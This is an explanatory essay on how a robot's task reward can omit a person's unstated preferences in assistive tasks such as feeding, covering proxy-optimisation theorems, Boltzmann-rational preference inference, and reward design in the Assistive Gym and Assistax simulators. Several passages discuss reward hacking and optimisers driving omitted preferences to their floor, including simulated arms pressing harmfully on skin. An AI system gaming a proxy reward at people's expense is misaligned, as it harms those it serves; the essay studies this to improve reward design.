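# When a robot's task reward leaves out a person's unstated preferences in shared physical tasks

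## Task reward, preference reward and the gap between them

Assistive robots give people physical help with everyday activities such as eating, drinking, washing and dressing. A typical one is a robotic arm, often mounted on a wheelchair, that brings spoonfuls of food to the mouth of someone who cannot easily eat unaided. Engineers who train such an arm have to define what counts as doing well, and the obvious measure is delivery. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019), a simulator of robotic care, scores the feeding task itself on whether the spoon gets closer to the mouth and whether food goes in. The person being fed also wants the arm not to bring the spoon at their face too fast, press it hard on their lip or spill yoghurt on their shirt. A score based only on delivery does not reward the arm for meeting these preferences.

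Engineers usually train such an arm with reinforcement learning. The robot tries a movement, receives a number (the reward) for how it went, and over many attempts shifts towards movements with higher rewards. The result is a policy, the rule the robot uses to choose its next action based on its observations of its own joint angles, the position of the person's head and the force at the tip of the spoon. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory that a reward can include, such as peak force or the amount of food spilled. A preference weight is a number for how much one feature matters to a given person.

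### The additive model

Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, write the person's judgement of a trajectory $\xi$ as a sum of two parts:

$$r_H(\xi) = r_{\text{task}}(\xi) + r_{\text{pref}}(\xi; w)$$

The task reward $r_{\text{task}}$ is the score for completing the specified task. The preference reward $r_{\text{pref}}$ depends on how the robot does it, and combines features such as force and spills using the person's preference weights $w$. The total, $r_H$, is the human reward. The robot maximises $r_{\text{task}}$ alone. The reward gap, meaning the difference between what the robot maximises and the human reward, is therefore exactly the preference reward. (Qin and colleagues also measured in simulation what this gap does to a feeding robot.)

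When a model adds task reward and preference reward together, enough task reward can offset any amount of discomfort. That seems acceptable if a spoon arrives a little fast, but not if it hurts the person. A comfort threshold, the greatest contact force a person accepts at a given part of the body, works more like a limit than something to trade off against task reward, and the additive model can only imitate it with a very large penalty.

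How much a gap matters depends on the loss it causes, which is the human reward of the best available behaviour minus the human reward of the behaviour the robot chooses. The loss can be zero, because the robot might do what the person wants anyway.

$$\text{cost} = \max_{\xi} r_H(\xi) - r_H(\xi_R), \qquad \xi_R \in \arg\max_{\xi} r_{\text{task}}(\xi)$$

Here is an invented example. Suppose the arm has only three ways of bringing the spoon in.

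| Trajectory | Task reward | Preference reward | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and firm | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| Moderate | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| Slow | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The robot picks the fast trajectory because it has only the task reward to go on, and that trajectory's task reward is the highest, at 10. The person gets a reward of 4 when the moderate trajectory would have given 8, so the gap lowers the person's reward by 4 points. Choosing the moderate trajectory would have lost 1 point of task reward and gained 5 points of preference reward. The slow trajectory has no gap, since its task reward and human reward are equal, but its human reward is still 2 points lower than the moderate one's. An engineer who tried to shrink the gap to zero would therefore overshoot, because the person wants the food as well as gentleness.

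### Indifference and trade-off

If the moderate trajectory in the invented example also earned a task reward of 10, its human reward would rise to 9. The fast and moderate trajectories would then tie on task reward, and the robot's choice between them might depend on something nobody chose on purpose, such as the random numbers that training started from. The gap would be 5 if the robot chose the fast trajectory and zero if it chose the moderate one. This gap is due to indifference, because closing it wouldn't reduce the task reward. In the original table, the moderate trajectory earned less task reward, so closing the gap meant a trade-off.

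The tie and the trade-off require different amounts of knowledge about the person. Suppose the engineer gives the robot the task reward plus $\lambda$ times the preference reward. Under the tie, the fast trajectory scores $10 - 6\lambda$ and the moderate one $10 - \lambda$, so any positive $\lambda$ rules out the fast one. Under the trade-off, the fast, moderate and slow trajectories score $10 - 6\lambda$, $9 - \lambda$ and $6$, so the robot picks the moderate one only when $\lambda$ is between 0.2 and 3. Below that range it picks the fast trajectory, which is too rough, and above it the slow one. The range is wide mostly because the example has only three options. If the arm can move at any speed, a slightly wrong $\lambda$ makes its speed slightly wrong.

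In real tasks, satisfying a person's preferences probably lowers the task reward at some times and not at others. A robot arm with time to spare can slow down near the person's mouth without delivering less, but once time runs short, slowing down further reduces how much it delivers.

### Why the preferences go unstated

A robot's reward often omits these preferences because nobody asked the person about them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, compare a reward function to a contract, which leaves things out because the drafters make mistakes, because some terms are hard to enforce, and because thinking of everything takes a lot of effort. Reward designers face the same pressures. They can check fairly easily whether food went into the mouth, but deciding what else to measure, and then measuring it, takes more work.

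Asking people does not always help either, because these preferences are "often difficult to articulate", as Qin and colleagues write. A person can say "gentler", but few could say how many newtons they mean, or at which point in the robot's approach.

Preferences also vary between people, and in the invented example no single default trajectory suits everyone. Suppose the preference reward depends only on roughness, of which the fast, moderate and slow trajectories have 6, 1 and 0 units, and let $w$ be the person's weight on each unit. The table above describes someone with $w = 1$. The arithmetic is the same as for $\lambda$. The fast trajectory is best for a person with $w$ below 0.2, the moderate one for $w$ between 0.2 and 3, and the slow one for $w$ above 3.

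Finally, people discover some preferences only through experience. A person who has never been fed by a robot may have no view about how hard the spoon should press until it does. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) formalizes this by modelling a person who acts on a current estimate of their own reward, with an average error over all steps so far that shrinks towards zero. If people learn this way, a robot that stops updating its estimate of someone's preferences after the first meal is relying on their least informed choices.

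### Reading the weights from behaviour

Preferences that nobody states can still show in what people do. To get from behaviour to weights, a robot needs some assumption about how the two connect, and most work uses the noisily rational model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people choose a behaviour with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward to them:

$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r_H(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} \exp(\beta\, r_H(\xi'))}$$

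The sum runs over all the options the person had. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best one. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always picks the best option.

Suppose the person guides the arm by hand through one of the three invented trajectories, and take $\beta = 1$. The chances depend on whether the person minds roughness:

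| Trajectory | Chance if $w = 1$ | Chance if $w = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and firm | 1.6% | 72.1% |
| Moderate | 86.7% | 26.5% |
| Slow | 11.7% | 1.3% |

A robot that starts with even odds between these two kinds of person, and sees the person choose the moderate trajectory, should use Bayes' rule to raise its probability that $w = 1$ to 77%, without asking any questions. A second moderate choice raises it to 91%. A single slow choice would raise it from even odds to 90%, because someone who does not mind roughness would almost never give up that much task reward.

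Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this reading to behaviour that does not look like a choice between trajectories, including pushing the arm and switching the robot off. They work out which options the person implicitly had and which robot trajectory each option corresponds to. Switching off corresponds to whatever the robot had done so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing corresponds to the robot carrying on. In the invented example, suppose an interrupted bite is worth 0. The fast trajectory is worth $10 - 6w$, so a perfectly rational person would stop it only if $w$ were above about 1.7. A noisily rational person might stop it at a lower weight, so when someone does stop it, the robot should lean towards a weight above 1.7 without being certain.

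Two derivations support the exponential form. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) derives it by assuming that a person sees the value of each option with random error. The formula follows exactly if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve. Jeon and colleagues assume that a person's choices are, on average, within a fixed distance of the best, and derive the form by taking the most random pattern of choice that meets this condition.

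According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods for learning rewards from people's choices treat $\beta$ as one fixed number. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting it too high is especially harmful, and the invented example shows why. Suppose the person minds roughness, has a true $\beta$ of 1, and one day accepts the fast trajectory by mistake. A robot that assumes the right $\beta$ still assigns about a 2% probability that the person minds. A robot that assumes $\beta = 3$ assigns less than one in 100,000 and will need a lot of evidence to correct its estimate.

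People also make systematic mistakes. Under this formula, a person whose tremor always moves the spoon in quickly would look like someone who enjoys it that way. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) concludes that if a model cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, no amount of watching them will recover the right reward. However, the 2022 work on rationality levels finds that a noisily rational model with a learned $\beta$ can approximate many known biases. I expect the tremor case to be among the harder ones, since no value of $\beta$ makes a consistent push in one direction random.

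Under the formula, the relative odds of two options also do not depend on what else is on offer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) counts this among the formula's attractions, but argues that researchers should look for alternatives. The property is awkward for robot arms because an arm can follow an enormous number of nearly identical trajectories. Adding a fourth trajectory that differs from the moderate one by a millimetre lowers the predicted chance of the slow trajectory from 11.7% to 6.3%, although nothing has changed for the person.

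### When leaving things out does serious harm

In the three-trajectory example, the person loses 4 points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when such a loss has no limit. In their model, a state of the world has $L$ attributes, and the person wants more of each. Resources are finite, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot receives a proxy for the person's utility that counts only some of the attributes, and it keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can.

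Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, so the process would not have settled.

The second theorem gives the condition under which ending at the floor is disastrous. For any given level of utility, there is a set of states that the available resources allow and that are worth at least that much to the person. If this set is compact for every utility level (roughly, moving far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or drops utility below that level), then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes the person below any given level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Without compactness, this guarantee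 fails.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two goods, $x$ and $y$, neither of which can fall below 0. The person's utility is $x + y$, and the resource limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best state has both goods at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. A robot that counts only $x$ ends with $x$ at about 4.25 and $y$ at 0. This lowers the utility of someone who started with 3 of each good from 6 to 4.25, but it slightly raises the utility of someone who started with 2 of each, from 4 to 4.25, because the floor at 0 limits how much $y$ they can lose. Neth's first objection is that the theorem guarantees harm only where floors are low, and they may not be. He also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies plainly do harm in such cases too.

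A feeding robot partly meets the conditions. If its reward counts only delivery, the reward is an incomplete proxy. But delivery and the person's other preferences don't always compete for resources. Moving faster may deliver more food when time is short, but spilled food doesn't reach the mouth, so the reward already discourages some spilling. Where the gap comes from indifference, roughness doesn't increase the reward, so the robot has no incentive either to minimize gentleness or to preserve it.

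Engineers partly control the floor. Erickson and colleagues limit the strength of each motor in their simulated robots so that the robots are less likely to learn to apply high forces. In the theorem's terms, this raises the floor on gentleness. A weak arm can still hurt a lip, but the harm it can do is limited. The first theorem therefore applies to feeding robots wherever there is a real trade-off, while the second, which concerns unlimited losses, mostly does not.

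Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give another reason to doubt the worst case. They note that most known examples of reward hacking, where a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, are benign. In their model, random or simple behaviour is safe and catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence, which a feeding arm does not come close to having. Their claim that random behaviour is safe applies less well to feeding arms, though. Their example is an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there, but an untrained arm's incompetence makes it dangerous when it is waving a fork near someone's eyes.

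Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. The robot can keep the omitted attributes unchanged, which is hard when nobody has listed them. Or the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that matter most then. The second solution suits meals, because the person has a chance to say something at every bite. Improvement is guaranteed only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for the person to react. The person must also be able to intervene, which may be the hardest condition to meet for someone with very limited movement.

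A reward can include every attribute a person values and still lead to bad outcomes if it trades them off at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such proxies in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Their example is a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some scoring rules that rise with both still lead it to sacrifice satisfaction completely. They prove that such a proxy can reduce the value the person gets to a given level if and only if some efficient state, where no attribute can rise without another falling, is worth that little to the person. They show that these proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them.

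The invented spoon example fits this result. In the original table, all three trajectories are efficient, and a robot that gives preferences a positive weight below 0.2 still picks the fast one. When the fast and moderate trajectories tie on task reward, the fast one is no longer efficient, and a robot that gives both rewards a positive weight will never pick it.

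## Two simulators of robotic care that write preferences into the reward

Engineers can add the missing preferences to the reward before training starts. They have to choose a weight for each preference, and the robot then acts on those weights whether or not they suit the person it feeds. Assistive Gym uses the same weights for every simulated person. Assistax, a later simulator modelled on it, gives its simulated people different preferences, so researchers can test a robot on simulated people whose preferences differ from those it trained with.

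### The six tasks in Assistive Gym

Erickson and colleagues built their simulator on PyBullet, an open-source physics engine, and included models of four commercial robots. The Jaco and Sawyer have one arm each, and the PR2 and Baxter have two. Each robot can attempt six tasks.

| Task | What earns task reward |
|---|---|
| Itch scratching | Getting a small tool close to a random spot on the right arm and making small scratching movements there with less than 10 N of force |
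| Bed bathing | Moving a washcloth tool to the right arm and wiping off markers spaced 3 cm apart |
| Drinking | Bringing a cup to the mouth, tilting it and pouring in small spheres that stand for water |
| Feeding | Bringing a spoon to the mouth and getting the food in |
| Dressing | Pulling the sleeve of a hospital gown over the left hand and up towards the shoulder |
| Arm manipulation | Lifting an arm that hangs off the bed and laying it beside the torso |

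The scratching reward already includes a force limit, which most people would say concerns how the robot does the task. Whoever writes the reward partly decides which requirements count as preferences rather than as part of the task.

The simulated person has an average build, 40 movable joints and one of three impairments, which the simulator picks at random. A tremor makes the arm or head jump back and forth by up to 20 degrees either side of where the person is aiming. Weakness cuts joint strength to between 25% and 100% of normal, and stiffness cuts the joints' range of movement to between 50% and 100%. To rule out arm postures that real people cannot get into, the simulator uses a neural network trained on motion-capture data. When the network classes a posture as impossible, the simulator returns the arm to its position one time step earlier. The robot receives no penalty when a posture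 is strained but possible, because none of the penalties below measures posture.

### Seven penalties and their weights

At every time step the robot receives the task reward plus a preference reward, which depends on the current state $s$ of the robot and the person:

$$r_{\text{pref}}(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{7} \alpha_i\, \omega_i\, C_i(s)$$

Each $C_i$ measures how far the robot is violating one preference, $\omega_i$ is that preference's weight, and $\alpha_i$ is 1 if the preference applies to the task and 0 otherwise. (Erickson and colleagues write $r_H$ for this sum, but here $r_H$ stands for the total human reward.) A robot that never moves gets the highest possible preference reward, which is zero.

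| Penalty | Weight | Amount that costs 1 point in one time step |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the robot's hands | 0.25 | 4 m/s, adding both hands together |
| Force away from the target, such as the mouth | 0.01 | 100 N |
| Force above 10 N near the target | 0.05 | 20 N |
| Food or water spilled on the person | 1 | 1 particle |
| Food or water entering the mouth fast | 1 | 1 m/s |
| Force from a garment on the body | 0.01 | 100 N |
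| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 | 100 units of pressure |

The last column depends on four assumptions: speed is in metres per second, forces are in newtons, each penalty grows in proportion to what it measures, and one spilled particle counts as 1. Erickson and colleagues print a formula only for speed and refer readers to the source code for the other penalties. Sample code on the project's wiki page *6. Creating a New Assistive Environment* takes the speed from PyBullet, which gives it in metres per second if the robot's dimensions are in metres.

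Suppose a Jaco arm is feeding someone. In one time step its hand moves at 0.2 m/s, its forearm leans on the person's shoulder with 2 N, one particle of food lands on their shirt and another enters the mouth at 0.3 m/s. The spoon presses on the lip with less than 10 N, so that penalty is zero. The speed formula adds the speeds of the left and right hands, and for a one-armed robot it enters the same hand twice, which makes 0.4. The preference reward for the step is then

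$$-(0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.01 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.3) = -1.42$$

The spill makes up 70% of the loss and the leaning about 1%.

The penalties add up over an attempt, which lasts 200 time steps at ten steps per second. A one-armed robot whose hand moves at a steady speed $v$ for $T$ seconds therefore loses $0.25 \times 2v \times 10T = 5vT$ points, where $vT$ is the distance the hand has travelled. If it brings the spoon half a metre to the mouth, it loses 2.5 points whether it takes one second or ten. As printed, the formula rewards the robot for taking short routes and staying still once it has arrived, but gives it almost no incentive to approach slowly. (Reinforcement learning usually counts later penalties slightly less, which slightly favours delay.) If the robot also receives a reward at every step for being close to its target, as it does in the wiki's sample code, it scores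 higher by hurrying. Squaring the speed would fix this, because the ten-second approach would then lose a tenth as many points as the one-second approach.

Force adds up in the same way. Pushing on someone's shoulder with 100 N for a tenth of a second lowers the reward by 1 point, as does resting on it with 1 N for ten seconds. Most people would strongly object to the first and barely notice the second. The penalty for more than 10 N near the target is closer to a comfort threshold, but it uses the same figure for every person and body part. (The section on bed bathing gives people's measured limits.) It is unclear from the printed description whether this penalty counts the whole force once it passes 10 N or only the excess. Going from 9.9 N to 10.1 N would add about half a point per step to the penalty if it counts the whole force, but 0.005 if it counts only the excess.

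Together, the weights determine how much of one penalty the robot will accept to avoid another. On the assumptions above, the reward penalises one spilled particle as much as 20 cm of hand movement, or a tenth of a second of pushing on the shoulder with 100 N. Suppose the spoon can reach the mouth by a direct route on which the forearm leans on the person's shoulder with 5 N for one second, or by a route that is 20 cm longer and avoids the shoulder. Leaning loses 0.5 points and the detour loses 1, so the robot leans. Someone with a sore shoulder would want the detour. The reward includes both things this person cares about but weights them in a way the person would reject, which makes it the kind of proxy that Cross and colleagues analyse.

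Erickson and colleagues offer the weights as a baseline that users of the simulator can change. They do not report basing the weights on a study of people.

### Still people and people who help

In the first set of experiments, the person tried to hold still. For each of the 24 combinations of robot and task, Erickson and colleagues trained three policies from different random starts, each on 50,000 attempts of 20 seconds. They kept the policy with the highest reward at the end of training and tested it on 100 further attempts. For each task, they reported the success rate of the robot with the highest average reward.

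Success rates were 88% for feeding and 8% for arm manipulation. All four robots had negative average rewards for arm manipulation, from −162 to −228. The policies often slid the thin edge of the scooping tool under the arm and lifted with it, which put high pressure on the skin. To illustrate with invented figures, a lift that needs 20 N presses with 0.2 N per square centimetre if the tool touches 100 square centimetres of the arm, but with 4 N per square centimetre if an edge touches only 5. Erickson and colleagues penalised pressure separately for this task because lifting an arm takes considerable force, and spreading that force out makes it tolerable.

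This failure happened even though the reward included the pressure penalty. The robots lost a lot of reward through it, and they pressed anyway because training had not found a way to lift the arm gently. A robot that never touched the arm would have avoided the penalty. So an engineer who writes a preference into the reward still has to check what the trained robot does.

In the second set of experiments, the simulated person helps the robot. Someone with a tremor or weak muscles can often turn their head towards a spoon or raise an arm for a sleeve, and may prefer to. Erickson and colleagues modelled this with co-optimisation, a method from earlier work by Clegg and colleagues on robot-assisted dressing. They trained one policy for the robot and one for the person at the same time, and gave both the same reward, combining task and preference rewards. The two policies receive different observations,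 and the person's include their own joint angles. The person's muscles are just strong enough to lift the arm and head against gravity.

| Task | Success with a still person | Success with an active person |
|---|---|---|
| Itch scratching | 54% | 68% |
| Bed bathing | 24% | 81% |
| Feeding | 88% | 99% |
| Drinking | 72% | 79% |
| Dressing | 26% | 89% |
| Arm manipulation | 8% | Not tested |

They left out arm manipulation because an active person can often put their arm back on the bed without the robot. The 30.4% rise they report is the average gain, in percentage points, across the other five tasks. Dressing gained the most, at 63 points, followed by bed bathing at 57. An active person can help the robot reach difficult places. In scratching, for instance, the person learns to rotate their arm so that the Jaco can reach an itch on the underside.

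The comparison is loose because the best robot differs between the two columns for every task except scratching. For bed bathing, it was the Sawyer with a still person and the Jaco with an active one. When each robot is compared with itself, average reward was higher with an active person in 16 of the 20 pairings and lower in four. The Baxter's reward for scratching fell from 225 to 83. Some of these changes could be luck in training, since each pairing has only one selected policy.

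The success rates are also a poor measure of preferences because they count only whether the robot completed the task. A robot could feed someone successfully 99% of the time in a way the person finds unpleasant. The average rewards combine task reward and preference reward into one number.

### What co-optimisation assumes

Co-optimisation closes the reward gap by design, because the robot trains on the human reward, which includes the person's preferences. If training found the best policy, the gap would cause no loss of reward. (Qin and colleagues used the same simulator to study a robot without this advantage, as the next section describes.) A high score after co-optimisation is therefore evidence that a robot can satisfy preferences it has trained on, when the weights are right.

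The method also assumes that the person and the robot have exactly the same goals. Real people mostly do want the food to arrive, but the simulated person shares every weight in the robot's reward, including how much spills matter relative to speed and force.

The reward also has no penalty for the person's own effort. All seven penalties concern the robot's speed, the forces on the person's body and the food. If the person stretches for the spoon so that the robot moves 20 cm less, the shared reward goes up by a point, however tiring the stretch is. Some of the jump in bed bathing from 24% to 81% could come from the person doing more of the work, which the reward would count purely as an improvement, though someone with weak muscles might not.

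Finally, the simulated person has practiced extensively with this particular robot. Erickson and colleagues tested each robot with the partner it had trained alongside, and these pairs can settle on habits that work only for them. Hinckeldey and colleagues looked for such habits in their own simulator, Assistax, by pairing robots with simulated people who had trained with other robots. Some strategies were incompatible, and in one tooth-brushing case only agents that had trained together did well. In an earlier version of the work, they had found few distinct groups of strategies in three simpler tasks, which they took as a sign that those tasks need little coordination.

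### Assistax and its preferred ranges

The first version of the simulator *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) has three tasks from Assistive Gym (scratching, bed bathing and arm lifting) and 434 simulated partners with different degrees of joint weakness and stiffness. The 2026 version (Hinckeldey and colleagues) adds feeding and tooth brushing, and has 630 partners per task who also differ in their preferences.

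A population of that size is practical because Assistax runs on a graphics processor. A typical training run of 40 million time steps takes about 20 minutes, compared with about 8.3 hours for the equivalent in Assistive Gym, although Hinckeldey and colleagues call the comparison only indicative. In exchange, Assistax simulates less physical detail. It has only rigid bodies with simple shapes, so it has no cloth and no dressing task. Its feeding reward has no term for spilled food. The robot earns reward for keeping the spoon upright until it is near the mouth and then tilting it.

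Preferences in Assistax take the form of ranges. Each simulated person has a preferred range for the robot's contact force and another for the speed of its hand. Inside the range $[x_{\min}, x_{\max}]$ the robot scores 1. Outside it the score is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x-c)^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

where $c$ is the middle of the range and $w$ is half its width. (This $w$ is a width and has nothing to do with preference weights.) The default range for force is 1.5 to 3.5 N, which gives these scores:

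| Contact force | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 N | 0.04 |
| 1 N | 0.32 |
| 1.5 to 3.5 N | 1 |
| Just above 3.5 N | 0.61 |
| 4.5 N | 0.14 |
| 5.5 N | 0.01 |
| 10 N | Practically 0 |

The score drops by more than a third as soon as the force leaves the range, because the exponential equals 0.61 at the edge. This makes the upper end behave somewhat like a comfort threshold. Far outside the range, the score flattens out at zero. A robot that presses with 50 N therefore loses no more preference reward than one that presses with 10 N, and a robot that starts training at 10 N gains almost nothing by reducing its force to 8 N. If Assistive Gym's force penalties are proportional to force, they keep rising instead of flattening out.

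A robot can also be too gentle or too slow. The default range for speed is 0.06 to 0.14 m/s, and a hand that has stopped moving scores 0.04. This range suits scratching, where an arm that barely moves doesn't help, but it is odd for feeding, where a person might want the spoon to stay still while they close their lips around it.

The third preference is against repeated contact. After the first touch, the robot loses reward whenever its force on the person rises from below 0.1 N to above it, so one steady contact is penalized less than a series of pokes.

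Unlike Assistive Gym, Assistax uses each person's weights to divide a fixed total of preference reward, so if someone cares mostly about speed, most of that total depends on speed. In the appendix, the total also includes a term for efficient movement, and the contact penalty is subtracted separately. Because the maximum is the same for everyone, scores are comparable between partners, but two people whose weights have the same proportions look identical even if one of them minds everything twice as much.

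Hinckeldey and colleagues say they set the budget at 40% to 50% of the maximum reward per time step, but their table of maximum rewards per attempt fits that range for only two of the tasks.

| Task | Maximum task reward | Maximum with preferences | Preferences as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratching | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Bed bathing | 1,156 | 2,312 | 50% |
| Arm lifting | 11,280 | 15,792 | 29% |
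| Feeding | 4,700 | 6,580 | 29% |
| Tooth brushing | 3,140 | 4,396 | 29% |

In the lower three rows, the preference budget equals 40% of the task reward, or 29% of the total. The figure doesn't hold for every row as a share of the task reward either, because the budget is then 100% for scratching and bed bathing. For feeding, a robot that ignored preferences entirely could lose at most 29% of the maximum reward.

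A robot trained only on the task would probably lose less in Assistax, because the task rewards there already cover some of how the robot does the work. In scratching, the task reward is highest at 3 N and 0.1 m/s, both inside the default preferred ranges, so the robot would also earn much of the preference reward for a person with the default preferences. In feeding, the two rewards conflict mildly. The force part of the task reward is highest at 1 N, but a robot applying exactly that force would score only 0.32 on the default force preference. Raising the force to 1.5 N would bring the preference score up to 1 and reduce the force part of the task reward by 9%.

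The defaults describe only one person. For each of the others, the simulator randomly draws a lower force limit between 1 and 2 N and an upper limit between that value and 5 N. One person may want 1 to 1.4 N and another 2 to 4 N, so no single force satisfies both.

Hinckeldey and colleagues also trained robots and partners together with and without the preference rewards, and found no meaningful difference in how well the training algorithms performed. Because they rescaled the scores, the comparison does not show how much task reward the robots lost by satisfying the preferences.

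### Five training partners and 625 strangers

To test how a robot copes with new people, Hinckeldey and colleagues first trained the 630 teams, each of a robot and a simulated person. They then discarded the robots and froze the people's policies. They trained a new robot with a few of these people and tested it with the rest. Such tests are common in research on ad hoc teamwork, or cooperation with partners one has never met.

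Hinckeldey and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. They trained the new robot with only the five partners who put the most weight on speed, then tested it with the other 625. It did clearly worse with these strangers. The researchers plot the drop in performance as learning curves without giving a figure, but they attribute almost all of it to preference reward. The robot could still scratch, wash and feed people it had never met, but not in a way that suited them.

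The choice of training partners could produce this. In an invented example, all five put 90% of the budget on speed and 10% on force. A robot that always keeps to their preferred speed but never gets the force right still earns 90% of the preference reward, so it would gain little by learning about force. If it then meets someone who likes the same speed but puts 10% on speed and 90% on force, it earns 10%.

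The robot could fail in this way because it does not know what the new person wants and needs a way to find out, or because it has that information but cannot use it. Hinckeldey and colleagues write that when preference rewards are in use, both the robot and the person observe the preferences. Their appendix describes this observation as a list of seven numbers that give the ranges and the weights. They do not repeat this in their account of the test with 625 strangers, but the test uses preference rewards, so the robot most likely observed each stranger's exact preferences.

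On that reading, the robot generalised poorly because it had seen only five such lists in training. Even a linear rule for turning seven numbers into a target force has eight coefficients, which five examples cannot determine. A neural network has many more parameters, so it can learn what to do for each of the five lists without learning how its behaviour should change with, say, the upper force limit. All five training partners also put a high weight on speed, so the robot had no examples of what to do when that weight is low.

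Hinckeldey and colleagues could check this by training the same robot with the seven numbers blanked out. If the new robot did worse with strangers, the original was getting some use out of the list; otherwise, the original was ignoring it.

The result means that asking people what they want would not be enough alone for a real robot. Even if a new care home resident could state their preferred force in newtons, a robot trained with too few kinds of people might still press with the force its first five users liked.

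The loss shrinks considerably when the robot trains with more partners, or when the researchers draw the training partners and the strangers at random from the same population. Both changes give the robot a wider spread of preferences to learn from. But a robot that adapts to no one can also show little difference between familiar and unfamiliar partners. Suppose half of a large population wants 1 to 1.4 N and the other half wants 2 to 4 N. A robot that ignored the list would get its highest average force score by pressing everybody with 1.4 N. It would score 100% with the first half and about 28% with the second. Its average would be the same for people it had trained with and people it had not, even though half of them were getting the wrong force. To measure what those people lose, researchers would have to compare the robot with the best one available for each person, such as the robot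 that trained with that person.

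## A feeding robot that is told only the task

A robot that starts feeding someone at home usually has no list of that person's preferences. Qin and colleagues reproduce this situation in Assistive Gym by training the robot on the task reward alone and the simulated person on the full human reward. Under co-optimisation, both would train on the human reward, so comparing the two arrangements gives an estimate of how much is lost when the robot's reward leaves out the person's preferences.

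### Two agents with different rewards

Qin and colleagues model feeding as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). In a Markov decision process, an agent acts in steps, and the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and the action. A Dec-POMDP has several agents, here the robot and the person, and the chances of each next state depend on all their actions. "Decentralised" means each agent chooses its own actions, and "partially observable" means each observes only part of the state. The robot does not observe the person's preference weights.

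A standard Dec-POMDP has one reward that all the agents share, and Qin and colleagues' formal definition also has only one. But they then give the robot and the person different rewards, which strictly makes the model a partially observable stochastic game. The agents can then work against each other, whereas with a shared reward any change that helps one also helps the other. For example, a person who dislikes spills might learn to lean away from a fast spoon, which would raise their reward but make delivery harder.

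Other studies give both agents the same objective but withhold some information from one of them. In *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaboration Using Type-Based IRL* (Sengadu Suresh et al., 2025), a person and a robot sort produce towards a common objective, and the robot must infer which of several types of worker the person currently is. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) studies two agents that minimise the same objective when only one of them knows what it is. Qin and colleagues' robot is at a greater disadvantage because it maximises a different objective from the person's.

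### The simulated people

The preferences in these experiments concern three of Assistive Gym's penalties: food landing anywhere but the mouth, force on the body away from the mouth, and force above 10 N. Each simulated person has different weights for these penalties.

| Setting | Force away from the mouth | Force above 10 N | Each stray particle of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the simulator's defaults) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 |
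| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 10 |

The person in Setting 1 dislikes both strong force and spills, the one in Setting 2 mostly dislikes force, and the one in Setting 3 minds very little. Qin and colleagues say the person in Setting 4 is insensitive to force but hates spills. That fits the weight for force above 10 N, but not the weight for force away from the mouth, which is ten times the default. None of the settings varies the weight on speed, although they mention speed as a typical preference.

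The main results are averages over four settings, apparently 1 to 4. The weight on strong force is 1,000 times larger in Setting 2 than in Settings 3 and 4. If a robot pressed equally hard on all four people, about 90% of the average high-force penalty would come from the person in Setting 2, who minds force most.

### What the missing preferences cost

Qin and colleagues trained a simulated Sawyer arm once with a shared reward and once with separate rewards. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a policy in small steps.

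| | Shared reward | Separate rewards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reward | 116.0 | 109.1 | −6.9 |
| Penalty for stray food | −0.4 | −2.7 | −2.3 |
| Penalty for force away from the mouth | −0.8 | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| Penalty for force above 10 N | −2.1 | −4.6 | −2.5 |
| Success rate | 100% | 98.8% | −1.2 points |

The three penalties together grew by 5.5 points, which is 79% of the lost human reward. This calculation assumes that the printed penalties already include the person's weights, and the numbers support that assumption. For instance, every penalty for stray food in the single-setting results is a multiple of 0.5, as expected if each particle deducts 10 points and the penalties are averaged over 20 attempts.

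If Qin and colleagues tested 20 attempts per setting, they tested 80 in all, and a success rate of 98.8% means that 79 succeeded. One failure in 80 is too few to show that separate rewards make delivery less reliable, but it could account for the rest of the lost reward. The remaining 1.5 points per attempt add up to about 120 points over 80 attempts, roughly the reward for one successful attempt.

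The robot without the preferences delivers the food almost as reliably but treats the person more roughly. Its high-force penalty is more than twice the other robot's, and its penalty for stray food is over six times as large. An engineer who looked only at the success rates would probably consider the two robots equally good.

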